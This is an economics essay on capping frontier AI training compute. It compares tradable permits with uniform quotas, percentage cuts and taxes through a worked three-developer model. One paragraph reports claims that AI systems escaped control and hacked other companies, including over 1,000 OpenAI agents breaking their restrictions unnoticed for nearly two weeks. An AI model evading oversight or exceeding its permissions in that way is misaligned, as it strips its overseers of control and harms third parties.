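# Tradable compute permits versus government quotas for frontier AI training, compared on welfare

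## Limits on training compute and the two ways to share them out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Developers of the most capable models use ever more of it, and some legislators, researchers and AI company employees now want governments to slow or limit its growth. A regulator that limits the total also has to divide it among companies. It can give every company the same fixed amount, or it can issue permits for the total and let the companies trade them. Both methods can hold total compute at the same level, but they differ in which companies use it, and so in how much value remains under the limit and who gets that value.

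### What training compute measures

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation.

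The compute used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the number of chips times the operations each chip performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. A 120-day run, about 10⁷ seconds, on 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would use about 10²⁷ FLOP. That speed is roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, though real runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, so this chip count and duration are plausible.

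A limit on training compute does not cover inference, which is when a company runs a finished model to answer users' requests. From here on, *developer* means a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) and is subject to the limit.

### Why compute is the candidate for regulation

An AI model has three main inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a copy of the data or algorithms can make another, but compute requires hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues for regulating compute because of this difference and because few firms supply the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists similar properties: an authority can withhold compute, can measure it from chip speed, memory and the links between machines, and needs to watch only a few companies.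 Much of this measurement already happens because cloud providers log use and bill customers by the chip-hour, as Joel Christoph points out in the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

The AI chip supply chain is highly concentrated, even by the standards of arms control. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors.

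Developers also can't easily do without the specialised chips. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the largest successful training run across scattered locations at about 0.1% of frontier scale. He also cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together.

Compute is an input to training, but regulators care about what the model does afterwards. As Christoph concedes, "Compute is not harm". LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models a rule covers, alongside tests of the models' capabilities. A limit fixed in FLOP will also allow more capable models each year unless the regulator lowers it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

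### The harm that a limit targets

*External harm* is the expected damage from training that falls on people other than the developer. For example, if a model breaks into a stranger's computer system, the stranger bears most of the loss. The developer does bear the loss when a model fails and customers leave, so it has every reason to consider that risk in advance. But a developer that considers only its own profit will ignore external harm and train more than is best for society as a whole.

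Legislators cite cases of this second kind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. In one of its examples, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the restrictions on them, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The larger fears are new biological weapons and AI systems that humans can no longer control. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, concentrates on loss of control in *How to pace the US frontier*. It argues for limits mainly because slower progress gives researchers more time to study dangerous systems, and governments more time to react, before stronger ones arrive.

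The size of the external harm is disputed, and some critics reject the extreme scenarios altogether. Permits and quotas can be compared without settling this dispute, because the comparison takes the limit as given and is only about the effects of dividing it each way.

### Cap, quota and permit

A *cap* is the legal limit on total training compute across all developers in a period, such as a year. A limit on the size of each model would not restrict the total, because a developer could train twenty models just under it.

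Under a *uniform quota*, every developer gets the same fixed, non-transferable share of the cap, so if there are three developers, each may use a third of it. A *tailored quota* is also non-transferable, but the regulator sets it separately for each developer. One might get half of the cap and another a tenth. To set these shares well, the regulator needs to know a good deal about each company's business.

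A *tradable permit* gives its holder the right to use one unit of training compute or to sell that right. The regulator issues one permit for each unit of compute under the cap, and at the end of the period each developer must surrender enough permits to cover the compute it used. Trading, rather than an official's decision, determines how much each developer trains. A developer that expects to gain little from its next unit of compute can sell the permit to one that expects to gain more, at the *permit price* set by the market.

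The regulator can give permits away, either in equal parts or in proportion to past use, or auction them. Equal free allocation is the cleanest comparison with a uniform quota, because every developer starts with the same allowance under both and the only difference is the right to trade.

A cap makes permits scarce, and their total value (the permit price times the number of permits) is the *scarcity rent*. Developers receive this rent if the government gives the permits away, and the treasury receives it if the government auctions them, so the choice matters a great deal to the developers' shareholders.

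### Welfare, and what it leaves out

*Private value* is what a developer itself gains from its training compute, net of the cost of the compute. That cost covers chips, buildings and electricity, and excludes payments for permits. *Welfare* is the sum of all developers' private values minus external harm. For three developers using q₁, q₂ and q₃ units of compute,

W = V₁(q₁) + V₂(q₂) + V₃(q₃) − H(Q), where Q = q₁ + q₂ + q₃.

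V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the private values, and H is external harm, which here depends only on the total Q. Permit payments do not appear because they are transfers from the buyer to another developer or the treasury.

If developers use the whole cap under both methods, total compute Q and harm H(Q) are the same, so the better method is the one with the larger sum of private values. This comparison depends on two conditions. First, every developer must want at least its full quota. If one wants less, the remainder goes unused under quotas and both total compute and harm fall, whereas under trading another developer would buy the unused permits and train with them. Second, a unit of compute must do equal harm whoever uses it. If some developers are more careful than others, moving compute between them changes the harm even when the total stays the same, which is why some schemes attach risk weights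 to permits.

This notion of welfare is narrow. It leaves out whatever customers gain beyond what they pay, and it counts a billion dollars the same whether it goes to the owners of one company or is spread over a whole population. Ignoring distribution is a serious omission for this industry. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect a narrow group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centres, to capture most of the gains from advanced AI unless governments redistribute them. The redistributive policies they survey include state-issued compute permits, which are intended to spread income.

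The formula also leaves out concentration of power. A trade that raises total private value may put most of the world's frontier training in the hands of one company, and some people who favour limits care about that at least as much as the gain in value. Alexander fears that the present race will end with a single winner, either a company or a government, and that ordinary people will then have little say in what follows. Someone who shares that fear could accept a lower W in exchange for several developers of similar size.

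### The law in December 2026

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers face extra obligations. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. Neither law limits the size or number of models a developer may train.

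No known law caps total training compute. The United States and China, home to the major developers, have both refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reported this autumn. US Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The United States does regulate chips. Alexander notes that since January 2026, chipmakers selling under a scheme for exports to China have had to verify their customers' identities and submit chips to outside laboratories for performance tests. Complying with these rules creates some of the records that a cap would need, but the rules don't limit training.

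Even so, pressure for a limit has grown. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for regulation with the same aim.

### Proposals that rely on trading

Christoph's proposal is the most detailed. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for those runs in each period, and let developers trade permits denominated in units of compute. The permits would be *risk-weighted*, meaning that independent evaluators would assign each developer a multiplier, and a developer with weak safeguards would have to surrender more permits per unit of compute than one with strong safeguards. He would auction permits and spend some of the proceeds on audit and evaluation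 capacity in countries that lack it.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a market-based scheme for a different purpose, to reward developers for efficiency. They object that the industry's reliance on scale has sidelined academics and smaller companies and raised energy use.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down together. In Alexander's account of it, every AI company works under the same compute ceiling, much like a uniform quota. The plan also includes a cap-and-trade scheme, though only as a fallback for consumer hardware and not for developers. If production of phones and computers were heading for about twice its current level, governments might cap the output of chips that could be used for AI training and let producers trade within that cap.

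### Proposals that rely on fixed rules

*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States alone, sets limits as shares of each company's own compute. A company might have to spend at least 70% on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Requiring 100% to go to inference for outside customers would amount to a pause, and the group suggests a temporary pause as the simplest place to start.

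The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks or that could disempower humanity. It would also halt work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and safety rules. After that, companies would need a licence from the department to develop such systems, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The licence would cover a particular developer's work rather than a share of a fixed total, and the developer would have nothing to sell. Both versions of the bill are still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.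 By November, with a Democratic majority due to take office, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described it as gaining momentum.

The third fixed rule would restrict which chips can be made. Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, all at Berkeley, describe it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, drawing on a working paper they released with more than twenty other researchers in October 2026. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips built for inference, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. The pause could last a decade or more as older chips go out of service, and declared research at internationally governed sites would be exempt.

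## The shadow price of compute under a cap

The *shadow price* measures how scarce a cap makes compute. It is the gain in total private value from raising the cap by one unit, when compute is divided among developers to maximize that value. It also gives a test for any method of dividing the cap, because a method loses value if the developers that train value an extra unit of compute differently.

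### The model and the running example

Let xᵢ be the training compute that developer i uses (qᵢ in the welfare formula above) and Vᵢ(xᵢ) its private value. Q now stands for the cap, so the xᵢ can sum to at most Q. *Marginal value* is the slope of Vᵢ, written Vᵢ′, which is roughly the private value of one more unit of compute.

The model, like other recent models of AI development, assumes diminishing returns, so another unit of compute is worth less to a developer the more it already uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies how one lab should split its compute between research, safety and customers. In the paper's main scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a lab that halves its research compute slows its research by about 29%. Gan also assumes that stronger models do research faster, which could produce increasing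 returns over several years, an effect that a single-period model leaves out.

The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that any run below 8 units is worthless. Two developers that split a cap of 12 units equally would each have 6, so both would have a marginal value of zero and get nothing from their compute.

The running example has three developers, A, B and C, and its figures are invented for illustration. Private value is

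Vᵢ(x) = aᵢx − x²/2, with a = 10 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C.

Marginal value is therefore aᵢ − x. For A, it starts at 10 and falls by one with each unit. Each unit of compute causes external harm of 3, whoever uses it.

Without a cap, each developer trains until another unit of compute is worth nothing to it. A uses 10 units, B uses 7 and C uses 4, for a total of 21. Their private values are 50, 24.5 and 8, which total 82.5. Harm is 63, so welfare is 19.5. C's training lowers welfare because it is worth 8 to C but does 12 of harm to others.

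### The best division of a cap

Now suppose the government caps compute at 12 units, and A uses 6, B uses 4 and C uses 2. Their marginal values are 4, 3 and 2. Moving a tenth of a unit from C to A lowers C's value by about 0.2 and raises A's by about 0.4, so the total rises. Further moves from C to A raise the total until A has 7 units, B has 4 and C has 1. All three marginal values are then 3, and no move can raise the total.

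The same argument works for any number of developers. If two of them train and have different marginal values, shifting a little compute to the one with the higher marginal value raises the total. So in the best division, every developer that trains has the same marginal value, λ. A developer that does not train must value its first unit at λ or less, because otherwise giving it some compute would raise the total.

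The standard way to write this down uses a Lagrangian, which adds the limit to the thing being maximised and attaches a multiplier, λ, to it:

L = ΣVᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(Σxᵢ − Q),

where Σ means the sum over all developers. Setting the slope of L with respect to each xᵢ to zero, and allowing for developers that use nothing, gives three conditions:

- Vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every developer that trains.
- Vᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every developer that does not.
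- λ ≥ 0, and λ(Q − Σxᵢ) = 0, so that either developers use the whole cap or λ is zero.

The shadow price of compute is the rate at which V*(Q), the largest total private value possible under the cap, rises with the cap Q. This rate equals λ. Suppose the cap rises by a small amount dQ and each developer's compute changes by dxᵢ. Every developer that trains has marginal value λ, so its private value changes by λ·dxᵢ. The dxᵢ add up to dQ, so V* rises by λ·dQ however the developers share the extra compute, which gives dV*/dQ = λ.

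*Optimization with an equality constraint*, a University of Toronto tutorial, derives this result for constraints in general and illustrates it with a bribe. A law requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs, and an inspector offers to overlook a violation of size ε. The firm will pay at most about ελ. By the same reasoning, A, B and C together would spend up to about 0.3 on lobbying to raise the cap from 12 to 12.1.

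Narasimhan's *Water Filling in Communications* sets out almost the same problem for engineers sharing transmission power among channels. Suppose three connected tanks, one for each developer, have floors at heights 0, 3 and 6 (10 minus the developer's aᵢ). Twelve units of water settle at height 7, with depths of 7, 4 and 1. These depths are the best allocations, and λ is the distance from the surface up to height 10. With less than 9 units, C gets none.

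### How the shadow price moves with the cap

In the example, each developer that trains uses xᵢ = aᵢ − λ. While all three train, their compute adds up to 21 − 3λ, and setting this equal to Q gives

λ = 7 − Q/3.

This holds for caps between 9 and 21. At 21 or above, the developers have all the compute they want, so λ is zero. Between 3 and 9, C drops out and λ = (17 − Q)/2. Below 3, only A trains and λ = 10 − Q.

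| Cap | λ | A | B | C | Total private value | Harm | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 44.25 | 18 | 26.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 58.5 | 27 | 31.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 76.5 | 45 | 31.5 |
| 18 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 81 | 54 | 27 |
| 21 or more | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 82.5 | 63 | 19.5 |

Raising the cap slightly adds λ per unit to private value and 3 per unit to harm, so it increases welfare while λ is above 3. The best cap is 12, where λ equals 3. Compared with no cap, developers give up 13.5 of private value and other people avoid harm of 27. A cap of 9 or 15 gives only 1.5 less welfare than the best cap, while having no cap gives 13.5 less.

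λ is a rate, so it is exact only for small changes. Raising the cap from 12 to 13 adds about 2.83 to private value, a little less than 3, because λ falls along the way. The table also assumes the best division of each cap. An equal quota of 4 units each would yield only 60 from the same 12 units.

### Chip rents and permit prices

Developers pay for chips in addition to the shadow price. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rate for an Nvidia H100 chip from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. In December S&P Global Energy launched daily assessments of such rental prices in the United States. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, $4.50 buys 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $12.5 million. Real runs reach lower speeds, so they would cost more.

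Private value is already net of this cost, so λ is added to it. If chips cost r per unit of compute, the last unit a developer uses must bring in r + λ before costs. More expensive chips therefore lower λ. If the rent in the example rose by 1, every aᵢ would fall by 1, and λ at a cap of 12 would fall from 3 to 2. If the rent rose by 3, the developers would want only 12 units even without the cap, so the cap would have no effect.

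For a developer with its own chips, the cost of training is what it could have earned by using them for something else. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. When that pool is fully used, the cost of training includes the revenue the chips could have earned by serving customers.

Chips can have a shadow price of their own. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models the sale of spare capacity on a fixed fleet of chips and attaches a multiplier to the size of the fleet. The multiplier is zero when the fleet is not full. If chips are so scarce that developers can't reach the legal cap, all the scarcity shows up in the rent, and λ, the cap's shadow price, is zero. The rent equals λ only by coincidence. The two are more closely linked if the government caps chips instead of training.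 If the chips had no other use, developers would bid up the rent until it exceeded the cost of supplying a chip by λ per unit of compute, and the chips' owners would collect the difference.

The permit price equals λ under fairly simple conditions. A developer that takes the price as given trains until its marginal value before permit payments equals that price. All developers that train therefore have the same marginal value, as in the best division, and if they use the whole cap, that value must be λ. At a cap of 12, the permit price is 3. This is the formal version of Christoph's claim that trading allocates scarce compute to its highest-value uses. The result requires that the market cover all the capped compute and that no developer be large enough to move the price. These are demanding conditions for an industry with a handful of companies. Quotas also create a shadow price, but there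 is no market price to observe, so the regulator has to estimate it.

### Marginal harm and compute taxes

The *marginal harm* of compute is the external harm from one more unit, which is 3 in the example at every cap. The shadow price depends on the cap and on what compute is worth to developers, and it equals the marginal harm only at the best cap. A regulator therefore can't infer from a low permit price whether training is safe, only that the cap is loose compared with what developers want.

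Climate policy has used the term in both senses. Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007), in *The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon*, recommended that the British government use a "shadow price of carbon" based on the damage from emissions, set at £25 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2007. They acknowledged that estimates of the damage were very uncertain. Two years later the government began to value emissions at the marginal cost of meeting its reduction targets, which corresponds to λ (Department of Energy and Climate Change, *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, 2009). Regulators of AI would have even more reason to distinguish the two senses, because estimates of the harm from training vary far more.

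A *compute tax* charges developers a fixed amount for each unit of compute. They train until marginal value equals the tax, so a tax equal to λ gives each developer the same compute as the best division of the cap. In the example, A, B and C use 7, 4 and 1 units under a tax of 3. Arthur Pigou proposed taxes equal to marginal harm in 1920. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, notes that a regulator can do no better than such a tax when every user does the same harm per unit. At the best cap in the example, the shadow price, the permit price, the marginal harm and the best tax are therefore all 3.

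Growiec and colleagues apply this equivalence to a scheme in *Plan A*, separate from its trading scheme for consumer chips. Governments would cap the production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder and pay out the revenue to citizens. They treat the scheme as a tax on compute and robots combined with a universal basic income. They see permits as harder to evade than a tax because companies must buy them before building anything. A tax has a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass it by simple majority through budget reconciliation, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Opponents can often block other bills with a filibuster.

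The tax and the cap are no longer equivalent when the regulator is wrong about what compute is worth. Suppose it has set either a tax of 3 or a cap of 12, and a better algorithm then raises every developer's marginal value by 2. Under the tax, developers train 18 units and welfare is 63. Under the cap, they still train 12 units, λ rises to 5, and welfare is 57 even if the compute is divided among developers in the best way. The tax does better because each extra unit still causes harm of only 3.

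If every unit beyond the twelfth instead does harm of 10, welfare under the tax is only 21, while the cap still gives 57. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, in general, a cap does better than a tax when marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal value falls, and worse when it rises less steeply. Someone who expects the danger to climb sharply beyond some level of compute should therefore prefer a cap.

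Kang makes a different case for limits. If some users do more harm per unit than others and the regulator knows only the average harm, a ceiling on each user's consumption gives the best worst-case result. For AI training, that would be a uniform quota. But Kang's model has a very large number of small users, and it is unclear how much of the result holds with three or four developers.

### Bornstein and Bedi's permit model

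The closest published model to this one is Bornstein and Bedi's. Christoph's proposal covers training but has no equations, and the regulator in Gan's work divides a single lab's compute.

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company chooses x, the number of FLOP it spends in a year on inference. More compute reduces the model's error, which equals 1/xᵏ for some positive k, and each FLOP costs c. (They call the cost a, but here a already describes the developers.) The company's utility is

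u(x) = −1/xᵏ − cx.

Their Theorem 1 gives the company's choice without regulation. The slope of u is k/xᵏ⁺¹ − c, which is zero at x* = (k/c)^(1/(k+1)).

For the permit system they add an allowance Fᵢ, a fixed price b and a quantity y of permits sold, which is negative if the company buys:

u(x, y) = −1/xᵏ − cx + by, subject to x + y ≤ Fᵢ.

Theorem 2 gives x* = (k/(c + b))^(1/(k+1)) and y* = Fᵢ − x*. The multiplier on the allowance equals b, the permit price, because one more permit is worth what the company could sell it for. Since b is positive, the company uses less compute than in Theorem 1. With k = 1 and both c and b at 0.01, its use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

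Bornstein and Bedi's model covers inference because they think a cap on all compute for AI development would be too harsh on research. They also argue that inference brings in most of the revenue and accounts for an outsized share of emissions. The algebra would apply to training with little change, but it has no term for the danger of an AI model because their concern is efficiency.

The fixed permit price is a more serious limitation. Substituting y = Fᵢ − x into the utility gives −1/xᵏ − (c + b)x + bFᵢ. This is the unregulated problem with a higher cost per FLOP, plus a lump sum that the company can't influence, so the model describes a compute tax of b per FLOP with a rebate. The company's compute doesn't depend on its allowance, which is reasonable for one small company in a large market. But if a regulator halved every company's allowance, total compute in the model would stay the same,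 whereas in a real market permits would become more expensive and companies would use less compute.

The model also doesn't require permit purchases to equal sales. If every company is identical, with the numbers above and an allowance of 10, each wants to sell about 2.9 permits and none wants to buy. Bornstein and Bedi find that a permit system can make a company better off if its allowance is large enough. Utility rises here, from −0.2 to about −0.18, but the gain comes entirely from sales that could not happen. If total use had to equal total allowances, the price for identical companies with allowance F would be b = k/Fᵏ⁺¹ − c, which is λ, the marginal value of compute at F. This price is zero for an allowance of 10 and 0.03 for an allowance of 5.

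Under their rule, each company's allowance is its own FLOP output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor, so the total isn't fixed and can grow with the industry. They reject equal allowances as unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users and would, they say, have to serve fewer of them if it got no more than Harvey AI, a much smaller company. But by their own Theorem 2, OpenAI would use the same amount of compute with a smaller allowance and buy more permits. The cutbacks they fear would come from equal quotas without trading, which they don't model. They compare their system only with no regulation.

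## Why equal quotas lose value when developers differ

Under a cap of 12 units of compute, A, B and C produce a total private value of 69 if they use 7, 4 and 1 units. If the government instead gives each of them a fixed quota of 4 units, A produces 32, B produces 20 and C produces 8, for a total of 60. All three use their whole quota, so total compute and external harm are the same in both cases, and the equal quotas reduce total private value by 9.

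At 4 units each, the marginal value of compute is 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. C's fourth unit adds only 0.5 to its private value, while a fifth unit would add 5.5 to A's. If three units moved from C to A and B kept its 4, C would lose 4.5 and A would gain 13.5. The net gain of 9 equals the whole loss from equal quotas.

### The general loss

Suppose there are n developers and each one's marginal value falls at the same rate b, so that Vᵢ(x) = aᵢx − bx²/2. In the example, b is 1. Let ā be the average of the aᵢ.

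In the best division, each developer uses xᵢ = (aᵢ − λ)/b units, where λ is the shadow price. These amounts add up to the cap Q, which gives λ = ā − bQ/n. An equal quota is Q/n, so the gap between the best amount and the quota is

dᵢ = xᵢ − Q/n = (aᵢ − ā)/b.

As a developer moves from its quota to its best amount, its marginal value goes in a straight line from λ + bdᵢ to λ. The average along the way is λ + bdᵢ/2, so its private value changes by λdᵢ + bdᵢ²/2. The dᵢ add up to zero because every unit that one developer gains, another gives up. The λ terms therefore cancel when we sum over developers, and

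loss = Σ(aᵢ − ā)²/(2b).

In the example, the loss is (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 9. The sum of squares is n times the variance of the aᵢ, so the loss grows with the variance and quadruples if the gaps between developers double.

The formula is exact if every developer uses its whole quota and would train at least a little under the best division of compute. In the example, this holds for caps between 9 and 12, where the loss is always 9. At a cap of 6 the loss is slightly smaller, 8.25, because C can't use less than zero compute. But total value is also much smaller at that cap, so equal quotas waste 19% of the possible value, compared with 13% at a cap of 12.

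In this model the loss is zero exactly when the developers are identical or the quota is too large to hold anyone back, which in the example takes a quota of 10. If the slopes also differ, the loss is zero exactly when all developers have the same marginal value at the quota, which could happen by coincidence between quite different companies. The zero loss for identical developers also depends on diminishing returns.

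If the aᵢ stay the same, a steeper fall in marginal value (a larger b) makes the loss smaller, because the quota then puts fewer units in the wrong place. With b = 2, the developers want half as much compute, and at a cap of 6 the loss is 4.5. But if we know only that the developers would use 10, 7 and 4 units without a cap, then with b = 2 their marginal values must start at 20, 14 and 8, and at a cap of 12 the loss is 18. A regulator that sees only how much compute each developer uses therefore can't tell how much its quotas waste.

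### Evidence from pollution control

Economists have studied the same problem for pollution, where the cost of cutting emissions varies between plants. *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies* (Newell and Stavins, 2000) derives formulas much like the one above and applies them to American power plants. Using little more than the average and spread of the plants' emission rates, it estimates that a market for sulphur dioxide would cut compliance costs by 38% compared with a uniform emission rate. A far more detailed study it cites estimated 43%. For nitrogen oxides in the eastern states, it estimates costs of $0.98 billion under a market and $1.99 billion under a uniform rate, a saving of 51%.

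To compare these figures with the example, we measure the value developers lose relative to having no cap. They lose 22.5 under equal quotas and 13.5 under the best division, which is 40% less. The example's numbers are invented, so the match is no evidence about AI, but it suggests that the gaps between A, B and C aren't outlandish.

Newell and Stavins cite a review of ten air pollution studies in which conventional regulation cost between 1.1 and 22 times the minimum. They also point out that a uniform emission rate lets a bigger plant emit more. They knew of no actual policy that gave every firm the same absolute quantity, as a uniform compute quota would, and thought such a rule unreasonable for firms of different sizes.

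### The best uniform ceiling

Comparing the two methods at 12 units somewhat favours the best division, because 12 is the total that suits that division. A regulator that has to use a uniform limit could choose a different total.

With a quota of 4 each, welfare is 60 − 36 = 24. If the regulator raises the limit, only A and B train more, because C already has all the compute it wants. At a limit of c units, raising it slightly adds (10 − c) + (7 − c) to private value and 3 + 3 to harm for each unit of increase. These are equal at c = 5.5, where welfare is highest. A and B then use 5.5 each and C still uses 4, for a total of 15. Private value is 71.25, harm is 45 and welfare is 26.25, compared with 33 for the best division.

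The fair comparison reduces the welfare gap from 9 to 6.75. Most of the remaining gap comes from C, because three of its four units do more harm than they are worth to C. A uniform limit low enough to stop C from using those units would make A and B lose far more value.

### Equal percentage cuts

The regulator could also cut every developer's compute by the same percentage. Without a cap the three developers use 21 units, so to reach 12, each keeps 4/7 of its use. A gets about 5.7 units, B gets 4 and C gets about 2.3. Total private value is about 67.3 out of a possible 69.

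The rule does well because a developer's past use is a rough guide to how much it values compute. With equal slopes, the rule's loss is the loss from equal quotas multiplied by the square of the fraction by which use is cut, which here gives (3/7)² × 9, or about 1.65. The loss grows as the cap tightens. At a cap of 9, the cut is 4/7 and the loss is about 2.9.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total use | Private value | Harm | Welfare |
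| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quotas of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Uniform ceiling of 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 15 | 71.25 | 45 | 26.25 |
| Equal percentage cut to 12 units | 5.7 | 4 | 2.3 | 12 | 67.3 | 36 | 31.3 |
| Equal percentage cut at its best level (38%) | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 13 | 70.5 | 38.9 | 31.5 |
| Best division | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

The example probably makes percentage cuts look better than they are, because it assumes that marginal value falls at the same rate for all three developers. Past use doesn't show whether one developer's marginal value falls much faster than another's. In the nitrogen oxides case, where slopes varied a lot, Newell and Stavins estimated that a market would still cost 44% less than equal percentage cuts.

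A bigger problem is that developers can inflate the baseline if the regulator announces that next year's quotas will be proportional to this year's use. Without a cap, each developer trains until one more unit is worth nothing to it, so it loses almost nothing by training slightly more. If C trains 4.5 units this year instead of 4, it loses 0.125 of private value, but its quota rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 units, which is worth about 0.36 in every later year. A gains about 0.62 a year by doing the same. If all three developers do it, their gains largely cancel out, but the extra 1.5 units cause 4.5 of harm before the limit takes effect.

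Permits have the same weakness if the government hands them out in proportion to past use, a practice Bornstein and Bedi describe as grandfathering. The standard remedy is to base the allocation on use from before anyone expected the law. But this industry changes so quickly that such a baseline soon has little to do with what developers need. Gan reports from Anthropic's filing that the company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. A 2025 baseline would give too few permits to a company that grew late and too many to one that has since lost interest.

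### The AI Futures Project's fixed shares

The AI Futures Project's proposal, under which at least 70% of a company's compute would go to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, is also a proportional rule. A company with twice as much compute may use twice as much to make its models more capable. The shares apply to current compute, so companies have no baseline year to inflate, but the total isn't capped. A company that wants one more unit for capabilities can buy 20 more units of compute and put 19 of them to the required uses. This is expensive, though much less so for a company with plenty of customers waiting.

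The AI Futures Project worries that companies could find an easier way around the rule by letting an outside firm use their models to generate training data, counting this as customer use, and then taking the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data, with auditors inside each company to check.

Equal shares would also affect companies very differently. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its compute spending on research and development in 2025. The 27% leaves out free users, who would count as outside customers, so Anthropic may be closer to 70% than it looks. Anthropic would still probably have to move a larger part of its compute than OpenAI, and the rule doesn't account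 for which company gains more from research.

### Why developers value compute differently

The clearest public evidence that developers value compute differently is a pair of leases. In May 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to rent Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. A month later Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). By November SpaceX made more than half its money from renting out compute, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, warned that this might pay better than developing new AI, according to Udinmwen's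 *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

A company that rents chips to a rival presumably expects to gain less from using them itself. SpaceX's reasons for renting out Colossus 1 were partly technical. It had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the mixture of chips was unsuitable for training xAI's Grok but good enough for Anthropic to answer its users' requests. The leases are therefore strong evidence that the same hardware is worth different amounts to different companies, but weaker evidence about the value of training compute.

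Several other differences between developers bear more directly on training:

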